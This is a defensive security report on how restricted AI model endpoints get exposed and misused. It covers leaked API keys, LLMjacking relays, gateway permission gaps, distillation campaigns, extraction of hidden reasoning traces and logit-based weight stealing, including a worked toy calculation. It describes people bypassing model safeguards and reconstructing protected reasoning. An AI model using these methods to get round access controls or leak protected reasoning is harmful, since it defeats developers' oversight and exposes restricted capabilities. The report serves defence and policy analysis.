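The strongest measure against scanning is to give the server no public address, so that a scanner has nothing to connect to. Cisco recommends putting model servers on private networks that people can enter only from trusted addresses or through a VPN, an encrypted connection that requires a login. But contractors still need a way in, and anyone inside the network can keep guessing the endpoint's address. Internal host names can also leak through certificate logs. A developer can prevent this by using a "wildcard" certificate, which covers every name under a domain without listing them, or by issuing its own internal certificates.

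Uniform error replies keep outsiders from learning whether a guessed model name is real. The server gives the same answer, after the same delay, whether the model doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to use it. The delay matters because a server that checks permissions only for real names may take measurably longer to respond to them. Uniform replies cause some confusion for honest users, which the developer can reduce by recording the true reason where its support staff can see it.

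Unguessable names then work as a supplement. They are most useful before a launch, when few people need the name and a guesser has the most to gain. They also make decoys more effective. A developer can create fake models, which no legitimate user has any reason to request, with names that follow its usual pattern, and give the real model a random name. Even if the real name also follows the pattern, nine fakes give a guesser who can't tell which names are likelier a 90% chance of hitting a fake first.

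A decoy has to behave like a real server. Elzer and colleagues timed a real Ollama server and copied its delays, including a wait of more than 50 seconds to imitate loading a model. Visitors to their decoy often asked for simple arithmetic or a reversed string of letters, probably to check that a model was really there. On the open internet, a decoy mostly attracts automated scanners. Inside a vendor environment, where every caller has an account, a single request to a decoy would be enough reason to follow up by phone.

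GreyNoise advises owners to raise an alert when someone sends rapid requests to many models. This alert would easily have caught the two busy addresses GreyNoise observed, but quieter visitors may send too few requests to trigger it. In Elzer and colleagues' data, the typical address sent a decoy only two or three requests, and about 65% of the addresses contacted just one of the four decoys. A developer that counts failed requests separately for each address would miss a search spread over hundreds of addresses, so it should also count requests for unknown model names for each account and across the whole service. No such alert will catch a person who got the exact name from a colleague or a stolen file, because that person doesn't have to guess.

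## When does knowing the address become working access?

An outsider who sends a request to the right address with the right model name should be refused. He gets an answer instead if he has somebody's API key, if he can use a contractor's valid account, if a key made for one service also works on others, or if the gateway confirms the account but never checks whether that account may use the model. These failures often combine. In Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview incident, the contractors had obtained a key they shouldn't have had, and it also worked on models outside their assigned work.

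### Leaked keys and the xAI models

API keys are too long and random to guess. A key for Microsoft's Azure cloud is a string of 52 random letters and digits, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which the company filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys. But the gateway can't identify who is sending the key, so anyone with a copy gets the customer's access.

Keys leak because people copy them. A programmer pastes one into a script to test something, then publishes the script on GitHub without removing the key. Thieves run programs that search public code for keys, and they also find them in data stolen from companies. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026), citing the security company GitGuardian, reports that about 28.65 million keys, passwords and other secrets leaked in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Leaked secrets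 for AI services rose by 81%.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had two such leaks in 2025. In the first, a member of its technical staff left a key in code on GitHub. GitGuardian, which scans public code and sends automatic warnings, alerted the employee on March 2. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian told xAI's security team directly. xAI told GitGuardian to file a report through its bug bounty program, and a few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub.

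The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models (fine-tuning is extra training for a particular task). They included an unreleased model called grok-2.5V, a research version of it, "tweet-rejector", and grok-spacex-2024-11-04, which GitGuardian thought xAI had trained on SpaceX data. Strangers could have queried any of these models for at least 59 days, though there is no public evidence that any did. Carole Winqwist of GitGuardian warned that an attacker might use such access to alter a model or plant code in the supply chain. Both would require more than the ability to send queries, and nobody has reported that the key allowed anything else.

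On July 13, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published a script containing another xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, including one created four days earlier, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The code was removed soon after a researcher emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the article appeared on July 14, so anyone who had copied it could still use it. Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining the government. If the key was left over from that work, xAI could have prevented the leak by canceling it when he left.

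### Storm-2139

In the xAI cases, strangers had the opportunity to use private models, while in the case Microsoft calls Storm-2139, strangers actually used a model on a large scale and at other people's expense.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group used DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft offers through its Azure OpenAI Service, to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group got every key, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members collecting exposed credentials from public sources.

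A user typed a description of the image they wanted into a simple app, which sent it to the group's *reverse proxy*, a relay server. The relay forwarded the request to Azure with a stolen key and the matching address and model deployment, then returned the image to the user. The request Azure received looked like one from a paying customer. The relay let many people share a key, including people who couldn't have written the software themselves. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described one relay with over 3,500 users, but that number may be unreliable because Microsoft suspected that several of the people writing to its lawyers were members of the group blaming each other.

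Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and got a court order that let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The scheme therefore probably ran for at least five months after Microsoft first noticed it, though any single key may have lasted a much shorter time. The teiss article *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports evidence that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

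Microsoft requires customers to meet eligibility criteria before using the Azure OpenAI Service, but the group got around this by using stolen keys that belonged to approved customers. On Azure, these keys work for requests to a model, while creating or reconfiguring a deployment goes through a separate control plane interface. The thieves could query DALL-E as customers could, but nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that they controlled the servers behind it.

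### A market in stolen access

The security company Sysdig coined the term *LLMjacking* for this kind of theft (LLM stands for large language model). In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) described thieves who broke into a computer through a known software flaw, took the cloud credentials they found there, and ran a script that could test credentials against ten AI services. In this case they targeted Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. Before using a credential, they checked whether the victim was recording prompts. The relay software they appeared to be using was designed to reject Amazon keys with recording switched on.

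Brucato estimated what a thief could cost a victim by using Claude 2 at the maximum rate Amazon allowed. That was 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day.

Two years later, real bills had exceeded this theoretical worst case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these break-ins exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that charges at some organizations reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. In one case the thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second.

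The thieves rarely need all that capacity themselves. Some specialize in breaking in, and others run relays that pool stolen keys and sell access to them, which Google calls "LLM Mixers". Sugue (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that one such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, while a victim company's bill reached almost $1 million.

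Other sellers look for servers that need no key. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The researchers identified three linked groups that together found exposed endpoints, tested them and sold the access.

### A key that opens more than its owner knows

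For over a decade, Google told programmers that its API keys were not secrets. A website that shows a Google map has the key in its page, where any visitor can read it. Google then let the same keys work for Gemini, its AI model. Willison (2026) describes a developer who creates a key and puts it in a web page for Maps, where it is harmless. When the Gemini API is later enabled, the key also works for Gemini, though the developer has not changed it or published anything new.

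Joe Leon of Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 keys in this position, including some of Google's own. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon explained that an attacker with such a key could read uploaded files and charge AI usage to the owner's account.

The key wasn't a secret when these people published it, so they hadn't been careless. Google was at fault for extending existing keys to a new and more sensitive service without requiring their owners to approve the change. If an AI developer made the same mistake internally, every existing key would work on each new model as soon as an engineer loaded the model onto the servers. Gemini has since stopped accepting keys with no restrictions on which services they can access, and Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* reported that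 Gemini would refuse all keys of the old type by September 2026.

### A contractor asks for the wrong model

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to rate the answers of model A. Model B is unreleased and not part of his work. He works out B's name and puts it in his request in place of A's. Whether he gets an answer depends on what the system checks. The table also covers a thief who copies the contractor's key and uses it from somewhere else.

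| What the system checks | Contractor requests B from the vendor's office | Contractor requests B from home | Thief requests A | Thief requests B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Identity and network | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Identity and a list of permitted models for each account | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Identity, network and the list | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

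If the gateway checks only identity, the contractor can use model B because his key is genuine. Adding a network check keeps out a thief who has the key, so the system can look secure when the developer tests it from outside. But the contractor can still use B from his desk, where he is on the right network. A list of the models each account may use stops him, because the gateway finds only A under his account and refuses the request. The list alone would still let the thief use A, so the developer needs both the list and the network check.

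The list can fail in ways the table doesn't show. If it names the models an account may *not* use, the account can use B until someone adds B to the list, and an unreleased model is the one most likely to be missing. The list should instead name only the models the account may use. The gateway also has to check the model that will answer the request, because developers often provide a name, such as "latest", that points to whichever model is newest. An account with permission for "latest" could get access to B when an engineer points that name to B, without anyone changing the account's permissions.

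A list might have helped xAI too, since few employees are likely to need 60 models through one key. A key limited to two models would have exposed only those two.

### What the defences cost

Each of the standard defences makes honest work slower or more fragile, which is the main reason developers don't apply all of them everywhere.

Credentials that expire after an hour would have made the xAI leaks almost harmless, since the copies on GitHub would probably have stopped working before anyone read the first warning. But programs have to keep fetching new ones, and if the service that issues them fails, everything that depends on it stops, which may end an experiment left running overnight. Expiry also does little against an intruder who can issue new credentials. Sugue describes one who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to avoid the victim's controls, while watching the billing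 page to see how much he was costing the company.

A developer can tie a key to a device by storing a second secret in a chip that signs each request and never reveals the secret. Tying a key to a network is simpler, because the gateway only has to check that each request comes from a listed IP address. Either way, a copied key doesn't work elsewhere. Storm-2139's relay sent its requests from outside the victims' networks, so network restrictions would probably have made the stolen keys useless. These restrictions inconvenience people who travel, replace a laptop or run programs on rented machines whose addresses change.

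Someone has to maintain the permissions for each model, and if access to new models is denied by default, some approved partners will be locked out on launch day. For a restricted model, this is better than letting in people who aren't approved, because a locked-out partner complains within hours, but someone who gets access by mistake may never report it.

The default also has to hold when a credential is stolen. Cloud providers make customers request access to some models before using them, but Brucato called this a "speed bump" because approval usually comes quickly. The later break-ins support that view, since thieves switched on AI services that several victims had never activated and ran up their bills. A developer can avoid this by giving the right to enable a model to a different account from the one that uses it, but work may then have to wait until a second person is available to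 approve it.

Giving each vendor worker a separate account lets a developer trace and cut off one person, but the accounts are a lot of work to manage when vendors employ tens of thousands of people, many of them for a few weeks. A developer can go further and give vendors a separate gateway that connects only to the models they are testing. A mistaken permission then exposes much less, but engineers must set up a new connection each time vendors start testing another model.

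Alarms on spending and request rates work well against LLMjacking because resellers use so much. Few companies have enough normal traffic to hide 500,000 unexpected requests in a working day. A hard cap limits the loss even if nobody is watching, but it may also shut down a company's own product on its busiest day. Alarms would be unlikely to catch someone who used a model as lightly as the Discord group said it did. At Mythos Preview's prices, a person generating 100,000 tokens of code a day would use $12.50 worth, too little to notice beside the partners' own use.

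Companies are bad at canceling leaked keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that over 64% of the leaked credentials it confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The figure covers secrets of all kinds, and GitGuardian sells tools for managing them, but its explanation is plausible. Teams often don't know which programs use a key, so they fear that canceling it will break something customers rely on. A developer can reduce that fear by replacing keys on a regular schedule, because engineers then have to write programs that can handle the change. Warnings must also reach someone who can act. xAI's first warning went to one employee, and the key worked for two more months. Anthropic acted far faster after its tip about the contractors.

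Google's investigators also recommend phishing-resistant login, such as with a hardware device that staff plug in or tap. This protects the web consoles where people create keys, but a program running unattended can't tap a device, so the keys it uses still need the other measures.

Microsoft advises customers to replace API keys with role-based access for serious work, or at least to monitor who has the keys and renew them regularly. But keys remain the default on most Azure services, and many customers will keep the default because it is convenient.

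### How many partners to let in

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by giving almost nobody access to a restricted model, but that would delay security fixes and keep outside evaluators without access from testing the model. Mozilla used early access to patch flaws in Firefox, and similar flaws stay open in other software while its makers wait for access. Very tight rules can also make access harder to track. An engineer who has to wait two weeks for an account may borrow a colleague's key, and the developer's records will then show the wrong person.

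On the other side, every partner adds people who can leak a key and places where they can leave one. A rough way to compare the options is to multiply the number of keys, the yearly chance that a key leaks, the days a leaked key keeps working and the number of models it opens. Suppose a developer issues 1,000 keys and 1% leak each year. If each leaked key works for 59 days and opens 60 models, the minimums for xAI's first leaked key, the total exposure is 10 × 59 × 60, or 35,400 model-days a year. Halving the number of partners would cut that to 17,700, while keeping them all but canceling leaked keys within a day and limiting each key to two models would cut it to 20.

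The leak rate is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. For most models, a developer gains far more by limiting what each key can do and cancelling keys quickly than by turning partners away. This also lets defenders keep their access.

This reasoning is weaker for the most dangerous models, because an outsider who wants one working exploit doesn't need 59 days of exposure and may need only one. The number of people with access also matters, especially for the versions without safeguards that evaluators use. Those versions are the strongest candidates for keys tied to developer-supplied machines, because a dozen evaluators can put up with a second laptop more easily than several thousand engineers can.

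## What can an intruder do with the interface alone?

An intruder who can only send requests and read the replies can use the model for work its developer would not have allowed, and can train their own model on the replies. In early 2024, an outsider could also calculate a small part of some models' weights from the numbers their interfaces returned.

### Using the model

Anthropic describes one attacker, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used a stolen AI API key for about three weeks. He broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit he had already breached. Anyone investigating the activity would have found the key owner's name on the account.

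The models in that case were on general sale. A restricted model such as Mythos Preview could also write working exploits for an intruder. An exploit keeps working after the developer cancels the intruder's key, until somebody patches the flaw.

Developers restrict dangerous abilities partly by training the model to refuse certain requests. The tendency to refuse is in the weights, so it applies at every endpoint that serves the same version, while filters work only where the operator has switched them on.

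Developers may have ordinary reasons to put fewer filters on an internal or vendor interface than on the public one. People hired to attack a model need to see its unfiltered answers, because a filter would hide the failures they are looking for. Someone rating two answers can't compare them if a filter has replaced one. Filters also block some harmless requests and use computing power, which engineers may not want to use on a quick test. Developers accept the risk because they know who their staff and contractors are. If someone steals or misuses a key, developers can no longer rely on that knowledge, but the filters are still off. They were off on the vendor traffic through which contractors reached Mythos Preview.

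An intruder with unfiltered access to a strong model would avoid the safeguards that led users to other models in two of Anthropic's cases. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class, and Anthropic judged the help to be mostly clerical. In the other, employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

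Filters don't catch everything, even when they are on. One person used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the work aimed to weaken a virus. That person was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers whom a reseller served through a single account, so Anthropic could not easily tell them apart. Another platform sent its traffic through a "zero data retention" service, which doesn't keep the text of prompts and answers, so investigators had less to read. Anthropic banned that platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

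### Training another model on the answers

Distillation starts with a large set of prompts in the areas the distiller cares about. He sends them to the "teacher" model, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. He then trains a "student", a model whose weights he already holds. The student predicts the teacher's answer to each prompt one token at a time, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, including on similar new prompts.

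The teacher's final answers don't show how it reached them. Before answering, current models write out a *reasoning trace*, a long series of intermediate steps that includes abandoned approaches and corrections. A student trained on traces can imitate the steps as well as the result, so developers usually show customers only a summary.

An ordinary research project can collect the number of examples needed. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teacher models whose weights are public. Compressing the traces cut the training text to between 12% and 30% of its original length.

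Someone with a single stolen key could collect a set of that size. At the 17 requests a second that thieves reached on one victim's account, 283,000 requests take under five hours. If each trace runs to 5,000 tokens, the set contains about 1.4 billion tokens and would cost roughly $177,000 at Mythos Preview's output price. A spending alarm on a vendor's account should easily catch that. If the thief spread the requests over two weeks, the rate would be about 14 a minute, which might go unnoticed among the requests of thousands of contractors unless the developer counts requests for each account.

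According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, how good the student model becomes depends partly on the number of answers and the computing power available to train on them. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the student also picks up general reasoning skills. A student trained on a leading model's answers got better at dangerous biological and cyber tasks even when the answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look dangerous, but the finding is plausible because the same reasoning skills help with many kinds of problem.

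Most of the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. The filters stay on the developer's servers. The student could learn to refuse requests only if its training data included refusals, and a distiller who wants useful answers has good reason to delete those.

### The campaigns of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported distillation campaigns by seven companies based in China. It gave counts for five of them:

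| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | A notable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | A fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Passing its own customers' requests to Claude |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | The same, for customers using certain coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Using Claude to clean up reasoning already collected |
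| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its own users' conversations through Claude |

The totals exaggerate Alibaba's lead because they cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day during its two weeks, more than half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. The other two companies had other ways to collect answers. SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had saved from their users, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the exchanges that passed through it.

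Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. That is heavy use, but not unusual for an account that runs a coding program. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

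Anthropic counted the exchanges in its own records, so the totals are probably accurate. Attributing the exchanges to particular companies takes more inference. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions but publishes only part of the evidence, and the companies it names are its competitors.

The US government made similar accusations the same month. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Five of those six are also on Anthropic's list. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory is not fully independent confirmation, but it also covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling 18 US models, including Fable 5. The agencies describe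 companies spreading requests over many accounts, cloud services and resellers to avoid detection.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies have taken billions of tokens from US models since 2024, likely with the government's awareness. The agencies do not say that Beijing ordered this. The token figure is probably far too low, because Alibaba's three months alone would come to about 150 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens an exchange.

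Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and restricted access helps to explain why. A company can open 5,000 accounts under false names to distill a model on general sale, but it would need an insider or a stolen key to reach one limited to a short list of approved organizations. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview had such a route.

### Getting at the hidden reasoning

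A program that works with a model over several turns has to send back what the model did earlier, including its reasoning. Model developers don't want the customer to read that reasoning, so they provide an encrypted copy, or a reference to a copy stored on their own servers, and recover the text for the model when the customer sends it back. The customer can't decrypt the copy but may be able to get a model to repeat the recovered text.

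According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek carried a reference from one conversation into a new one and got Claude to turn it back into the full trace. OpenAI found a similar campaign against its own models, with activity going back to early July. The operators got what they wanted by sending requests, and OpenAI stresses in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that they broke no encryption and compromised no database.

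In August 2026, researchers showed that a company's weaker model could reveal the encrypted reasoning of its stronger one at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI responded by stopping customers from replaying reasoning into other models. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Xint then found a way around the fix. OpenAI's compaction feature compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item so that work can continue. The model that had done the reasoning also did the compressing, so the August restriction didn't apply. Xint got a recent model's reasoning into one of these items and then had older models return it as readable text. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23 and paid Xint $6,000.

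Encryption protected the reasoning from the customer, but OpenAI's own service decrypted it for a model that didn't need it, which was an authorization failure. Xint argued that its method could support large-scale distillation, but didn't report training a model on what it recovered.

Developers have since made such extraction much harder. In an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's interface now drops the reasoning that followed it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a related measure that prevents new API accounts from altering what comes before the reasoning.

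It is less clear how much hiding the reasoning slows distillation. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, and those given exact traces beat those given summaries, even after a small amount of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for success. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that, once the student went through further reinforcement learning, simple attacks could match the gains from full hidden traces using data that customers can easily get from current interfaces. The results may differ because of the amount of extra training, or because a distiller can reconstruct something better than a summary from what the interface shows. The companies in Anthropic's report are all model developers and can afford the extra training, so hidden reasoning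 probably adds a moderate cost for them.

Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for those tokens and need them because the trace is often the first sign that an automated agent is going wrong. Javaheri and colleagues suggest defences based on analyzing many requests together, which would leave individual customers' replies unchanged. Anthropic already does something like this when it tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization before banning them.

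### Is distillation theft?

US officials tend to call these campaigns theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered an early accusation by Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, who said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, also calls distillation essentially stealing and compares it to a restaurant owner working out the recipe for a famous rival's best dish.

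US trade secret law allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully, so a cook who buys a dish and works out the recipe hasn't stolen anything. On that view, whether a distiller has stolen anything depends on how they got the model's answers.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that this kind of distillation often breaks the developer's terms of use, which users accept when they sign up for an account. The developer can close the account or sue, but it is hard to sue a company on another continent that has signed up under thousands of false names.

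Distillation is also routine, and companies often train small models on the answers of their own large ones. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the advisory itself recognizes distillation as a legitimate and useful technique. CyberScoop adds that artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies, accusing them of training on copyrighted work illegally. A company that defends training on other people's work without permission is in an awkward position when it complains that someone trained on its model's output.

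The awkwardness doesn't excuse using stolen credit cards and API keys, which is fraud whatever the answers are used for and is the strongest part of the case against the campaigns. A customer who pays under his own name but ignores the terms has broken a contract, and "theft" is a poor word for that. Some policy arguments don't depend on whether distillation is called theft. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls it a strategic vulnerability because it helps China's AI companies follow American ones more closely, which would be true even if every answer had been bought honestly.

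For an intruder on a restricted endpoint, little of this dispute applies. He had no permission to send the requests in the first place.

### Calculating weights from the scores

Distillation imitates a model without revealing its weights. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) showed that an outsider could recover one layer of a commercial model almost exactly.

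Before a model picks its next token, it has boiled the text so far down to a list of *d* numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The layer is a table of weights, *W*, with one row for each of the *v* tokens, and the calculation is

scores = *W* × hidden vector.

A further step turns the scores into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers (*d*) and the list has 32,000 scores (*v*), so just 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

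A model with five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows what follows from this. Suppose that three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1):

| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
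| tree | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The score for "fish" on prompt 1 is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, and the others work the same way. An outsider sees only the three columns of scores, but he can notice that the third is exactly twice the first minus the second. For "cat", 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and for "bird", 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. However many more prompts he sends, each new column will be some mixture of the first two. If the five scores could vary freely, he would need five columns before every new one was a mixture of those he already had. He needed only two, so *d* is 2.

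The first two columns also tell him most of what there is to know about *W*. Side by side, they form a table with five rows and two columns, equal to *W* multiplied by a small square table *G*:

*G* = [2 1; 1 3], where the semicolon separates the rows.

The intruder can't work out *G*. If a developer replaced *W* with *W* × *G* and adjusted every hidden vector to compensate, all the scores would stay the same, so the intruder couldn't tell the two models apart with any number of prompts. This is what recovering the layer "up to a linear transformation" means. Here *W* has ten numbers and *G* has four, so the scores determine six of the ten and leave four undetermined.

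With a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how strongly the scores vary in each independent direction. The strength drops sharply after the last real direction. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, the drop came at 2,047.

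The researchers knew of no commercial interface that returned the whole list of scores. But several, including OpenAI's, could return the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Programmers use this second feature, called *logit bias*, to steer what a model writes. Raising a token's score by a known amount could bring it into the returned group, and the researchers could then subtract that amount. They did this across the vocabulary to rebuild the complete list for each prompt.

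OpenAI gave them permission to try five models:

| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost to find it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were correct. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterward. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the lengths for the two GPT-3.5 models. This had limited effect, because Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness that month. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

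The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B it holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the weights, and in the 65-billion-weight version it holds about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. However, the length of the hidden vector gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which some developers keep secret. The result also showed that a commercial interface could leak exact weights.

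OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces before the researchers published, making the method impossible or more expensive. The paper suggested preventing customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, because the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. It also suggested adding random noise to the scores, but noise makes the model less useful and protects some information better than others. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested a toy model and could still find the hidden vector's length under heavy noise, while the recovered layer became steadily less accurate. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the scores according to a secret function of the hidden vector. Repeating a prompt would presumably produce the same change each time, so an outsider couldn't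 remove it by averaging.

Nobody appears to have extended the method to the rest of a large commercial model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services published in November, still uses the 2024 result as its example of exact extraction. Khilar argues that a better technique would not be enough, because very different weights below the last layer can produce identical outputs. In one toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a layer could change without altering any output, so querying could not reveal their values. Real models are far more complicated, and Khilar does not give a general proof.

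### What the interface doesn't give

An intruder has to copy the rest of the weights from a system that stores them or runs the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which studies how a thief might get weights out of a data center, assumes the attacker has already compromised the model server.

Without the weights, the intruder can't retrain the model himself. He may get it to answer a request it should refuse, but he has to do so again in the next conversation, whereas someone with the weights can permanently remove the refusals through training. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, but the altered weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can inspect the training examples and delete the altered model.

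The intruder also loses the use of the model when the developer cancels his access, but he keeps the answers he saved and any student model he trained on them. The student is usually weaker than the teacher, but it runs on his own machines, so the developer cannot switch it off.

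## How could an outsider get from the interface to the servers behind it?

An outsider has to control a machine behind the endpoint to copy the rest of the weights or change how the model runs. Asking the model a question doesn't normally give the outsider that control, because the server only uses the question as data for its calculations. If someone types a command to delete every file on the server, the model may write a reply about deleting files, but the server doesn't run the command.

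Keeping outsiders away from the servers depends on ordinary software working correctly. Before the model processes a request, other programs have to unpack it, read its settings and perhaps decode an attached image. A bug in one of those programs can let an attacker run their own code on the server by sending a specially crafted request (*remote code execution*). An outsider may also get in through a network port that the operator meant only for internal use, a machine that several customers share, or a credential that works on more systems than it should.

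### Flaws in inference software

Triton is a free NVIDIA program that can run models from any major AI framework. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in August 2025, describes three flaws that together could give an attacker complete control of a Triton server without logging in. Wiz blamed an error message that revealed too much about Triton's internals and a memory-sharing feature that didn't check which memory the caller was allowed to use. The missing check is the same kind of mistake as a gateway failing to check whether an account may use a model, but here it could help an attacker take over the whole server.

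NVIDIA fixed the flaws with version 25.07, 81 days after Wiz reported them. Particle.news' *NVIDIA Releases Triton Server Version 25.07 to Patch Critical Python-Backend Flaws* reported no evidence of attacks at that point. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* gives one of the three flaws a severity score of only 5.9 out of 10. Such scores usually rate each flaw separately, so an operator who fixes only the highest-scoring flaws can miss a dangerous combination.

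According to Wiz, an intruder who took over a Triton server could steal its models, read the data passing through it, change its answers and attack other machines on the network. The weights in the server's memory are unencrypted, but the server may hold only part of a large model, and the intruder would still have to copy them out of the data center.

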